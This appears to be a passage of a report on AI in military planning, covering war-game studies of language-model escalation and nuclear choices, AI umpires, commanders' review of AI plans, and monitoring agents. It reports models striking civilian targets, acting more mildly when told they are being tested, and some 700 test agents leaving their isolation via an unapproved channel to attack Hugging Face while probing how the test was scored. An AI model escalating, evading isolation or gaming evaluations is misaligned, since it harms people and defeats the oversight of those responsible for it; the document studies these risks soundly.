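Suppose an army has 100 supply depots, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its network. If the chances are independent, about ten depots will lose their networks, and rarely more than 16. If all 100 share a flaw that would make their networks fail together, there is a 90 per cent chance that none fails and a 10 per cent chance that all do. The average is ten in both cases, so a simulation that reported only the average could not distinguish them.

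A cyberattack, unlike a tank gun, can also stop working overnight, because the defender may update the software and close the flaw before the attackers use it. Using the flaw can also reveal it, which makes it useless against other targets. Since a single flaw can matter more than hundreds of agents, counting the enemy's agents could mislead a planner as badly as counting Iraqi tanks did in 1991.

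Governments keep their cyber operations secret, so modelers have no public equivalent of the daily records from Kursk. Tests on a copy of a network can show whether an attack would get in, but not how that would affect the battle. Two days without a supply network might stop one brigade but hardly affect another that has a week's ammunition and can track its supplies on paper. The earlier example of dividing 700 agents gave a 30 per cent chance of losing the supply network for two days, but a real headquarters would have little basis for such an exact figure.

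### What forecasting tournaments can and cannot show

AI systems also forecast events without simulating any fighting. In forecasting tournaments, they give probabilities for public questions, such as whether a government will fall before June, and the organisers score them once the answer is known. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A low average over hundreds of questions would be good evidence that a system can weigh public information, and few combat models have a record of that kind.

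Such a record would show much less about battle plans. In 2022 the US agencies correctly predicted that Vladimir Putin would order an invasion, a typical question in forecasting tournaments, but they misjudged how the fighting would go. A staff also needs forecasts for the plans it rejects, and nobody can score those because the plans are never carried out. Most tournament questions also don't involve an opponent who is trying to make the forecaster wrong.

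A headquarters could build a more relevant record of forecasts itself. Each evening, its simulation layer could forecast how many intrusions the defenders will find by morning and how long removing them will take. After a few hundred nights, the staff could check whether events given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time. Intruders probe military networks in peacetime too, so the headquarters could start before a war. If the forecasts proved accurate, it could give the layer more freedom to move defenders, although a good record against peacetime intruders might not last once an enemy used methods it had saved for war.

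## How language models behave as players and umpires in war games

A simulation layer can use language models to play the enemy and to rule on what each move achieves. Most experiments on such models measure how aggressive or consistent they are, but a forecast depends on whether the models choose what a real enemy would choose.

### The first experiments

Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study in 2024. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Eight agents running on the same model each led a country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from negotiations to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times. Every model escalated at first, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the jumps in escalation. GPT-4-Base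 escalated most, and it was the only model its developer had not trained further on human ratings of its answers.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that violent actions were still rarer than peaceful ones. They add that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem.

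Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. Later papers describe the result differently. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says only that they can be. Both report that changing the scenario changed the models' answers.

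### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

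In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

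GPT-5.2's play changed most when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated, but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. Just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it, Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

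The game's design probably explains some of the violence. In one scenario, Payne told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, with fictional states and set conditions for victory. He had no human players, so nobody knows how often people would also have used nuclear weapons in the same 21 games.

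A simulated enemy that escalates too readily can make a plan look better or worse than it is. If it reacts violently to provocation, plans with many cyber attack agents look too dangerous. If it escalates whatever the other side does, restraint looks useless and striking first may look like the best plan. A staff that used Payne's models as the enemy when testing a plan to deter an attack would probably conclude that deterrence fails.

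### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI asked much shorter questions, but many more of them. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country making the decision and some of the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

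The share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers.

This looks very different from Payne's results, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. One reason is that a game offers many chances to use a weapon. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would have a 28 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of using them at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. But GPT-5.2 used them in 64 per cent of its games, so repetition explains only part of the gap. The deadlines, the goal of winning and an opponent that retaliates probably explain much of the rest. An engineer therefore can't assume that an escalation rate measured with single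 questions will hold in a campaign.

Models differ enough that changing which one plays the enemy could change the plan a simulation recommends to a commander. Suppose a plan that assigns many agents to attack scores 100 if the enemy avoids nuclear options and 0 if it doesn't, while a defensive plan scores 85 either way. If the enemy chooses nuclear options 8 per cent of the time, as ERNIE did, the attacking plan averages 92 and ranks first. At GLM's rate of 23 per cent, it averages 77 and ranks second.

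A model's advice would also depend on the country it was advising. Across all eight models, the share of nuclear options was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate. In a sample of answers they reviewed, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A model that relies on published doctrine may be a reasonable guide to an ordinary crisis, but it could fail to predict a leader's decision to depart from that doctrine.

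All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is a serious fault in an adviser, since a commander who asks once could get either answer. Some variation is desirable in a simulated enemy, because a real leader's choice is uncertain too. But variation helps the forecast only if the model picks each action about as often as the real leader would, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, as Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and chose nuclear use most often.

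### Civilian targets

Agents' choices for their own side can also distort a forecast. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises across three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all of which now have successors. All three models attacked civilian targets, which the law of armed conflict forbids. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall's score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have missed much of the problem.

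If agents like these play both sides, a plan may score well because the friendly agents hit targets that a real force would have to leave alone. Engineers can partly prevent this by removing plainly unlawful actions from the friendly side's options. The enemy side should keep those options because a real enemy may not obey the law, but keeping them doesn't show how often a real enemy would break it.

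### Wording, language and tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* included extra sentences that told the model its state's survival was at risk and raised a nuclear strike as an option. These sentences had no significant effect on most of the models, but they increased the share of nuclear answers by up to 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM. Other changes have had larger effects.

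*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch, and only the language of the prompt changes. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A staff simulating a Chinese commander would have to choose whether the agent works in Chinese or English, with no obvious way to tell which is closer to the real person.

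The emphasis of a prompt also affects how much models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after text that primed them to think about coercion, and text about norms strongly reduced escalation. The study counts harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean war. A developer's country is a poor guide to how its model will behave. The study reports that Chinese models behaved differently from Western ones, but in Jensen and colleagues' results, the two most escalatory models and the least escalatory one were all Chinese.

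In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each war was described by five factors, such as the probability of success, and each factor was either low or high, which gave 32 possible wars. Each model rated every war ten times with an ordinary prompt and ten times with a sentence added at the start saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The added sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war.

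It also changed which factors mattered. The table shows how far the score moved, in standard deviations of a model's scores, when each factor changed from low to high. A high chance of success and high domestic support made the models more willing to fight, and the other three factors made them less willing.

| Factor | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
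| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The small rise for civilian victims could be chance. Most of the change came from the models giving less weight to everything else.

An engineer therefore couldn't correct a simulated enemy by adding 13 points to its willingness to fight. Suppose a staff is deciding whether to deter an attack by strengthening its defences, which lowers the enemy's chance of success, or by publicising how many civilians would die. Judging by the ordinary answers, stronger defences work better, but publicity works slightly better judging by the answers under test.

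Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and his sentence was much blunter than anything a military evaluation would probably include. But a model that recognised an evaluation without being told might also behave more mildly during it than in actual use. Framing a scenario as an exercise can also have the opposite effect. Models that had refused to take part in a nuclear decision became willing when it was presented as an academic game.

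### Whether a calmer model is a more accurate one

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is overdone. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to escalate readily because its developer had done little to train it against harmful answers. They used only the scenario that starts without an invasion or cyber attack, and ran each version ten times. They scored a conciliatory action as −2 and a nuclear attack as 60.

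With the original settings, the average score was 6.37. Asking each agent to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted reduced the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76. Asking for thoughts about balancing objectives and risk reduced it by 28 per cent. Elbaum and Panter also cut the score by up to 48 per cent by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times in the ten original simulations.

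This is good evidence that users can make a model less aggressive with little effort and no technical skill, but weaker evidence that the model would stay that way in a war. Elbaum and Panter tested one model in a scenario that started calmly, and in Payne's games GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced a deadline.

They also didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their objectives, or whether their choices became more realistic. Suppose a real enemy would escalate in 30 per cent of crises, and an added instruction makes a model escalate 57 per cent less often. A model that used to escalate in 70 per cent of crises would now match the enemy at 30 per cent, but one that already matched the enemy would fall to 13 per cent, making plans that provoke the enemy look safer than they are. Nobody can tell which has happened without knowing how often the real enemy would escalate.

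Lowering the temperature also narrowed the range of scores from roughly 1–12 to 1–5. This makes an adviser more predictable, but in a simulated enemy it may remove the rare violent runs that a commander most needs to prepare for. It would make sense to use different settings for the two jobs, aiming for restraint in agents that advise the commander and accuracy in agents that play the enemy.

### Language models as umpires

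In Rivera and colleagues' design, a language model also acted as a kind of umpire. After each day's moves, it described the state of the world, and the country agents based their next moves on that description. An odd description could therefore push the agents towards escalation, and researchers who counted only the agents' moves would attribute the escalation to the agents.

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested umpires separately. The paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and Epstein is affiliated with the Long Game Project, which made the exercise he used. He took 378 actions from nine games about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In these games, a player states the odds that an action will work, the umpire turns them into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die, plus any bonus, has to reach the target. Epstein kept the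 actions and the dice rolls the same and changed only the umpire:

- Under the rigid method, a formula sets the target and the bonus.
- Under the semi-rigid method, an AI starts from the formula's numbers and can adjust them within limits if it gives a reason.
- Under the free method, an AI sets the target itself.
- Under the panel method, four AIs rule separately and the median decides.

In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. The formula set a target of 9 and added a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded with a total of 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the free method, set a target of 12 with no bonus, and the same action failed.

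Epstein then had two of the AIs rule on the same actions again. Under the semi-rigid method, Anthropic's Opus 5 changed 2.9 per cent of the outcomes and Gemini changed 6.1 per cent. Under the free method, they changed 15.9 and 13.5 per cent. The umpire's freedom mattered more than which AI it was. Replacing one AI with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more than rerunning the same one did, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference.

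Small inconsistencies add up over a campaign. If a plan depends on five rulings and each has a 15.9 per cent chance of changing in a rerun, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58 per cent. If each ruling has a 2.9 per cent chance of changing, the figure is 14 per cent. More runs would average out this noise, but would not correct a mistake that the umpire makes every time.

Overall success rates can hide changes in individual outcomes. The panel reversed 40 of the formula's 378 outcomes, but because the reversals went both ways, the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. A staff that checked only the total would notice little, even if the attack on the enemy's radar had switched from success to failure. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and most of the AI umpires changed how often that finding appeared. The spread of the panel members'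 estimates did not indicate which rulings were fragile.

Epstein says he measured how much rulings vary, not whether they were right. The rigid method never contradicts itself, but its formula uses the odds the player states. A player who claims a 90 per cent chance instead of 60 lowers the target number from 9 to 3. If AI agents wrote the plans and also stated the odds, this method would consistently reward the most overconfident agent. A simulation layer should instead take its starting numbers from tests, such as how often an exploit works on a copy of the target network, and let an AI adjust them within limits. Epstein recommends reporting how often an umpire disagrees with itself and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. Officers could use those figures to find the few rulings that decide a plan's rank and review them personally.

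### Comparing models with people

Few studies compare models' choices with decisions that people made. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as students in four classroom simulations. Three covered international crises over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the fourth covered a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. With three to six options per decision, random picks would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

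Only one group of students played each country or organisation, so we don't know how often two groups would have agreed with each other. If they agreed only half the time, 54 per cent agreement between models and students would be excellent. The models weren't consistently more aggressive than the students, whose choices fell in the middle of the models' range. The students' choices also became more severe in the second round. Agreement was highest on the wildfire scenario and lowest on the Arctic one, which is a bad sign for simulating an enemy. The models emphasised cooperation and stability in their explanations even as their choices became harsher, so an officer couldn't judge how aggressive an agent was by reading its reasons.

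Students are not heads of government, and even experienced officers know that nobody will die in a war game. A stronger test would ask models to predict real leaders' decisions. Researchers would describe a crisis using only what the leader knew at the time, list the available options, and run the model many times to estimate the probability of each. They would record the forecast before the decision and score it afterwards, as forecasting tournaments do. They would also compare the model's forecasts with those of experts and with the historical average. If the model were no more accurate than the historical average, it would add nothing to the simulation. The researchers would also need to repeat the test in other languages and wordings, with and without mentioning that it is a test.

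Crises used to compare a model with real leaders would have to be newer than its training data, because a model trained on accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis can reproduce what Kennedy did. Few crises would qualify, and each new model would need newer ones. If leaders escalate in 10 per cent of decisions, then 95 per cent of the time a sample of 100 decisions would show a rate within about 6 percentage points of the true one, which is enough to detect a model that escalates in 20 per cent. With 20 decisions, the margin grows to about 13 points, and the test could easily miss the model's error.

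Such a test is not possible for nuclear use. Payne points out that the record covers only 80 years and includes no nuclear use in a crisis between great powers, which may reflect luck as much as restraint. Even if leaders used nuclear weapons in 5 per cent of such crises, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no use in 30 crises. Researchers could begin with decisions that rivals make often, such as whether to answer a naval patrol with one of their own or to leave a network after the defenders notice them. A model that predicted those well would be useful for simulating the early days of a confrontation, but its success would be little evidence that it could predict what a leader who is losing a war would do.

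## Whether commanders can check AI recommendations in time

A commander who finds a mistake in an AI system's plan can reject the plan before anyone acts on it, whether the mistake came from an aggressive model or a bad combat equation. But AI systems now produce plans much faster than anyone can read them, so she may not find the mistake in time.

### The Air Force trials

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. After the first, in April, Colonel Christopher Cannon said machine support could make battle managers' decisions much faster and better. Henley (2025) reported his remarks for the service's public affairs office in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

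The second trial, in July, covered a single task, matching weapons to targets already identified. Within two weeks, six companies and one military team watched crews work without software, then built tools to help them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people alone. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department says the software was as accurate as people. It also says that 70 per cent of one algorithm's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised that share to more than 90 per cent.

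Officials give different figures for the speed gain. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said the machines were 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on Ohlund's team, said the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which would make it 120 times faster. He also counted ten machine plans against three human ones, which is far less than a thirty-fold increase. The two men may have been describing different problems or tools. Claude was also more critical of the results. He says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that some machine plans weren't workable, such as choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

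In the third trial, in September, American, Canadian and British operators had to produce whole courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that they took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

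Ohlund himself gave reasons to be cautious about that gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems under time pressure. One operator had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone used unclassified substitutes for operators' usual data. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software, which a headquarters might not have time to do in a war. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Neither account gives the other tools' scores.

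### When a human check makes things worse

If 97 per cent of a tool's plans really were valid, an unreliable check could lower that share. Suppose an officer judges plans correctly 80 per cent of the time and replaces every plan she rejects with one from her own staff, whose plans are valid 48 per cent of the time. Out of every 100 plans, she would wrongly reject about 19 good ones and catch only two or three bad ones, and the share of valid plans would fall to 88 per cent. She would have to judge correctly more than 97 per cent of the time to improve on the tool. If only 70 per cent of the tool's plans were valid, the same officer would raise the share to 74 per cent.

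She does better if she replaces a rejected plan with the tool's next one. With the 97 per cent tool, the share of valid plans then rises to almost 99 per cent if the plans fail independently. But a tool that ignores cloud in one plan will probably ignore it in the next.

The calculation also treats all invalid plans as equally bad. A plan that wastes fuel does much less harm than a plan that leads to a strike on a hospital, so it would make sense for officers to spend their limited time checking the plans whose failure would do the most damage.

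### Six thousand plans

The July trial involved 20 problems in an hour, with roughly 300 solutions to each, or about 6,000 plans in total. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take 100 hours. With only three minutes per problem, a commander could read three solutions to each. Software has to choose those three, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools could already rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation.

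Choosing which options to show a commander can settle the most important question before she sees any of them. Suppose the software finds 300 ways to silence an enemy radar, of which 240 use bombers, 50 use missiles from a ship and 10 jam the radar without destroying it. If it ranks them by their chance of destroying the radar, the three it shows her may all be bombing plans with slightly different routes. She wouldn't know that jamming was possible, though a government trying to keep a crisis from spreading might have preferred it.

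A commander could instead ask for the best plan of each kind. Somebody must still define the kinds, but she can read the definitions before the fighting starts, which she can't do with 6,000 plans. Reading a random sample of the rejected plans is less effective. If she read ten of the 297 the software held back, she would have about a 29 per cent chance of seeing a jamming plan, and it would take ten minutes that she doesn't have. Her staff could read a sample after an exercise, though, and correct the ranking before a war.

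Software can check for mistakes that people already know about. For example, a simple program can reject every plan that relies on an infrared sensor under cloud, however many plans there are. Officers can then look for mistakes that nobody has written a rule for.

### The claim that AI makes planning 36 per cent faster

The speed of planning matters because time saved on writing plans could be used to check them. The most widely advertised figure comes from Scale AI, whose page *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* promises "36% faster" mission analysis but names no study. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays an item from Breaking Defense, attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization". It says planning teams using AI agents were that much faster than control groups and produced work of equal or higher quality. The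 same item promotes a Scale AI eBook.

The test doesn't appear to be public, and none of these pages names the organisation that ran it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many teams took part, how experienced they were, or who judged the quality. For now the number is a vendor's claim, though Scale AI may have a good study behind it.

The advertising also applies the result too broadly. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One, advertises a 36 per cent cut in "strategic and operational planning time". But the figure is for mission analysis, the second of seven steps in the US Army's planning process, in which a staff works out what an order requires and what stands in the way. If mission analysis takes 30 per cent of planning time, cutting it by 36 per cent saves only about 11 per cent of the total.

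One experiment on mission analysis is public. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compared 14 students at the Army's staff college, who worked by hand, with two students who built AI agents on a Palantir platform.

| | 14 students | Two students with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Total officer-hours | About 70 | 4 |
| Score for the briefing | 100% (the standard) | 60%, or 90% without the slides that rely on graphics |

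The agents wrote clearer problem and mission statements than the students, but they couldn't draw maps. They also left out risk assessments because their instructions had gaps. An omission like that may be harder for a commander to notice than a wrong number, since nothing on the page looks odd.

This was a single trial, and Weist and Kepley treated the students' briefing as a perfect score, which left little room for the AI to score higher. More importantly for a commander, the two hours consisted of one hour to set up the agents and one to generate the products, with no time listed for checking. If the other 12 officers had spent the three hours saved on checking, that would have provided 36 officer-hours. An army that uses AI to shrink its staffs, as many supporters of agents recommend, gives up most of those hours.

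### Deferring to the machine

People who have time to check may still not do it properly. In July 2025, a team in a war game at the US Army War College was allowed to consult Donovan, Scale AI's platform, and immediately asked it for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised the plan was flawed, but one member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the team nearly lost the game as a result. They call their evidence anecdotal, and one team's behaviour can't show how common the problem is.

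In another exercise that month, army strategists in training wrote a US response to a Chinese cyber attack with advice from an AI. Their final policy was far less aggressive than the AI's first suggestion, so they didn't simply defer to it. But neither the strategists nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, and checking every sentence of the AI's advice would not have revealed that omission.

Controlled experiments give firmer evidence, although few published ones use serving officers. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had 18 people choose which targets to engage. Reliable software made them faster. When usually reliable software made a mistake, their accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee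 good recommendations to let users inspect the raw data instead.

Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people trust its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may be different in a headquarters. But the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more likely to trust AI too much.

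Distrust causes problems too. The War Zone reports that a pilot in an earlier DARPA test switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced it would endanger him. Training therefore has to teach officers when a particular tool fails, which general warnings about AI won't do. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to practice making the models fail, and to think about a problem themselves before they ask a machine. The War College had already discouraged its team from using AI at the start of the game, but the team still seized on the AI's first answer once AI was allowed. Having each officer write down a preferred plan first might work better, because the commander could then see who had changed their mind and ask why.

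Incentives can undermine these checks. A columnist warns in The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* that if an army punishes a commander who ignored the AI and lost, others will learn to follow it blindly. To avoid this, the army would have to hold commanders accountable for whether their decisions were reasonable at the time, whatever the AI had recommended.

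### How long people spent on each target

In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. That is about one every 86 seconds. The article adds that Project Maven claims to have since reached 5,000 targets in a day, or one every 17 seconds.

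These rates don't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people can review targets at once. The Pentagon hasn't published review times or the number of reviewers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that some years ago an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people, split between two 12-hour shifts, worked on 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. At 5,000 targets, each would get less than three minutes. With 200 people, these times would be ten times longer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the US forces in the region, said during the war that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that could be true with any of these review times.

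An Israeli intelligence officer said that during the campaign in Gaza he had spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was male. He described himself as a stamp of approval. He was one of six anonymous officers Yuval Abraham relied on for an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine. Abraham reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military disputes the account.

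The military denied using AI to identify militants and said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently. Without records, outsiders can't determine how typical 20-second checks were. If the officers are right, a human reviewed every target but had no real chance to catch the errors. A reviewer can confirm that someone is male in seconds, but finding out whether he belongs to an armed group requires going back to the intelligence behind the recommendation.

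### Whether agents stay on their assigned tasks

A commander also needs to know whether the agents are doing the jobs she gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

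A list of assignments would have shown 1,200 agents working on an evaluation, even though 58 per cent of them took part in something else. Similarly, a headquarters order to assign at most 40 per cent of agents to attack limits how many receive that job, but it doesn't guarantee that the others stay out of the networks of enemy or neutral countries.

The incident doesn't show how often commanders could expect agents to stray, because these agents had hacking tasks, and agents drafting a supply timetable have less reason to break into anything. But it weakens the middle view, which relies on engineering controls, because the agents' isolation was such a control and it failed. The agents could also influence one another, so they didn't stray one at a time, whereas a commander might expect soldiers in a large group to do so.

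Reading all 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person more than 190 hours. Spot checks are much faster when the problem is widespread. With 700 of 1,200 agents off task, an inspector who looked closely at five random agents would have had a nearly 99 per cent chance of picking at least one that was off task. If only 12 had strayed, she would have needed to inspect about 260 agents for a 95 per cent chance. A single agent with access to a weapon could do serious harm, so spot checks can't replace strict limits on what each agent can reach.

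Software could monitor every agent by comparing its actual connections with its assignment. It would be safer if the agents couldn't access this software and if any language model it used were different from theirs. The commander's count should come from this monitoring, never from the agents' own reports.

### What a staff adds to its advice

Supporters of AI can reply that commanders have never checked everything themselves. A general doesn't read every patrol report or see every plan her staff considered. Her chief of staff brings her perhaps three options and has already rejected the rest for reasons she may never hear. If that counts as human command, so should choosing from three options that software has picked.

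This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a commander must review everything. Human advice is often wrong too, judging by the 48 per cent in the September trial, and officers sometimes tell a superior what she wants to hear. A headquarters can also run software on thousands of past problems and measure how often it discards a good plan, which would be impossible with a chief of staff.

Unlike copies of one AI model, staff officers have different backgrounds, so they tend to miss different things. If three officers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing an error, and they miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss it is less than 3 per cent. Three copies of one model with the same blind spot will all miss it. Real officers share training, so they aren't fully independent, but they also argue. Weist and Kepley note the concern that an AI's tidy plan can hide trade-offs that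 a human staff would have brought up in debate.

Wilcox and Metcalf add that good staff officers "own" a problem, because the outcome affects soldiers they feel responsible for. An officer with doubts may walk into the commander's office unprompted at midnight. An AI agent can list objections when prompted, and engineers could have a second model do this for every plan. That would restore some of the debate a staff provides, but not an officer's knowledge of which battalion is exhausted if nobody has entered it in the data.

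After a year with her staff, the commander has also learned which of her officers exaggerate. She can learn how an AI tool tends to behave in the same way, but a vendor may replace the model behind it overnight. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks, so what she has learned could go out of date several times a year.

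Jensen and Strohmeyer want human experts to be able to take over if the networks fail. That requires officers who can still plan without AI, and a staff that only approves machine plans will lose that skill.

A headquarters could test how well its officers check AI plans by slipping flawed ones into exercises without telling them. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. If the officers catch 18 of 20 flawed plans, their approval is a safeguard. If they catch six, the commander should assume that 14 in 20 would get through in a war, and let the software act only where she could accept that many flawed plans being carried out.

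## What happens when decisions rest on simulated outcomes

Officers who check AI plans carefully still tend to choose from the top of a ranking. The top plan is usually worse than its score suggests, even when the simulation is fairly good and nobody has tampered with it. The problem grows if an enemy or the headquarters itself has a reason to influence the scores, and it matters most when a government uses the scores to decide whether to fight.

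### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a simulation layer scores 1,000 plans by how well each would serve the commander's goals. The plans' true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of them are worth between 45 and 55. Each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the top-scoring plan scores about 86 but is worth only about 57.

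The two sources of variation combine to give the scores a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the average, which gives 50 + (3.24 × 11.2), or about 86. Real differences between plans make up 25/125, or a fifth, of the variance in the scores, so about 7 points of the winner's 36-point lead over the average are real and the other 29 are luck.

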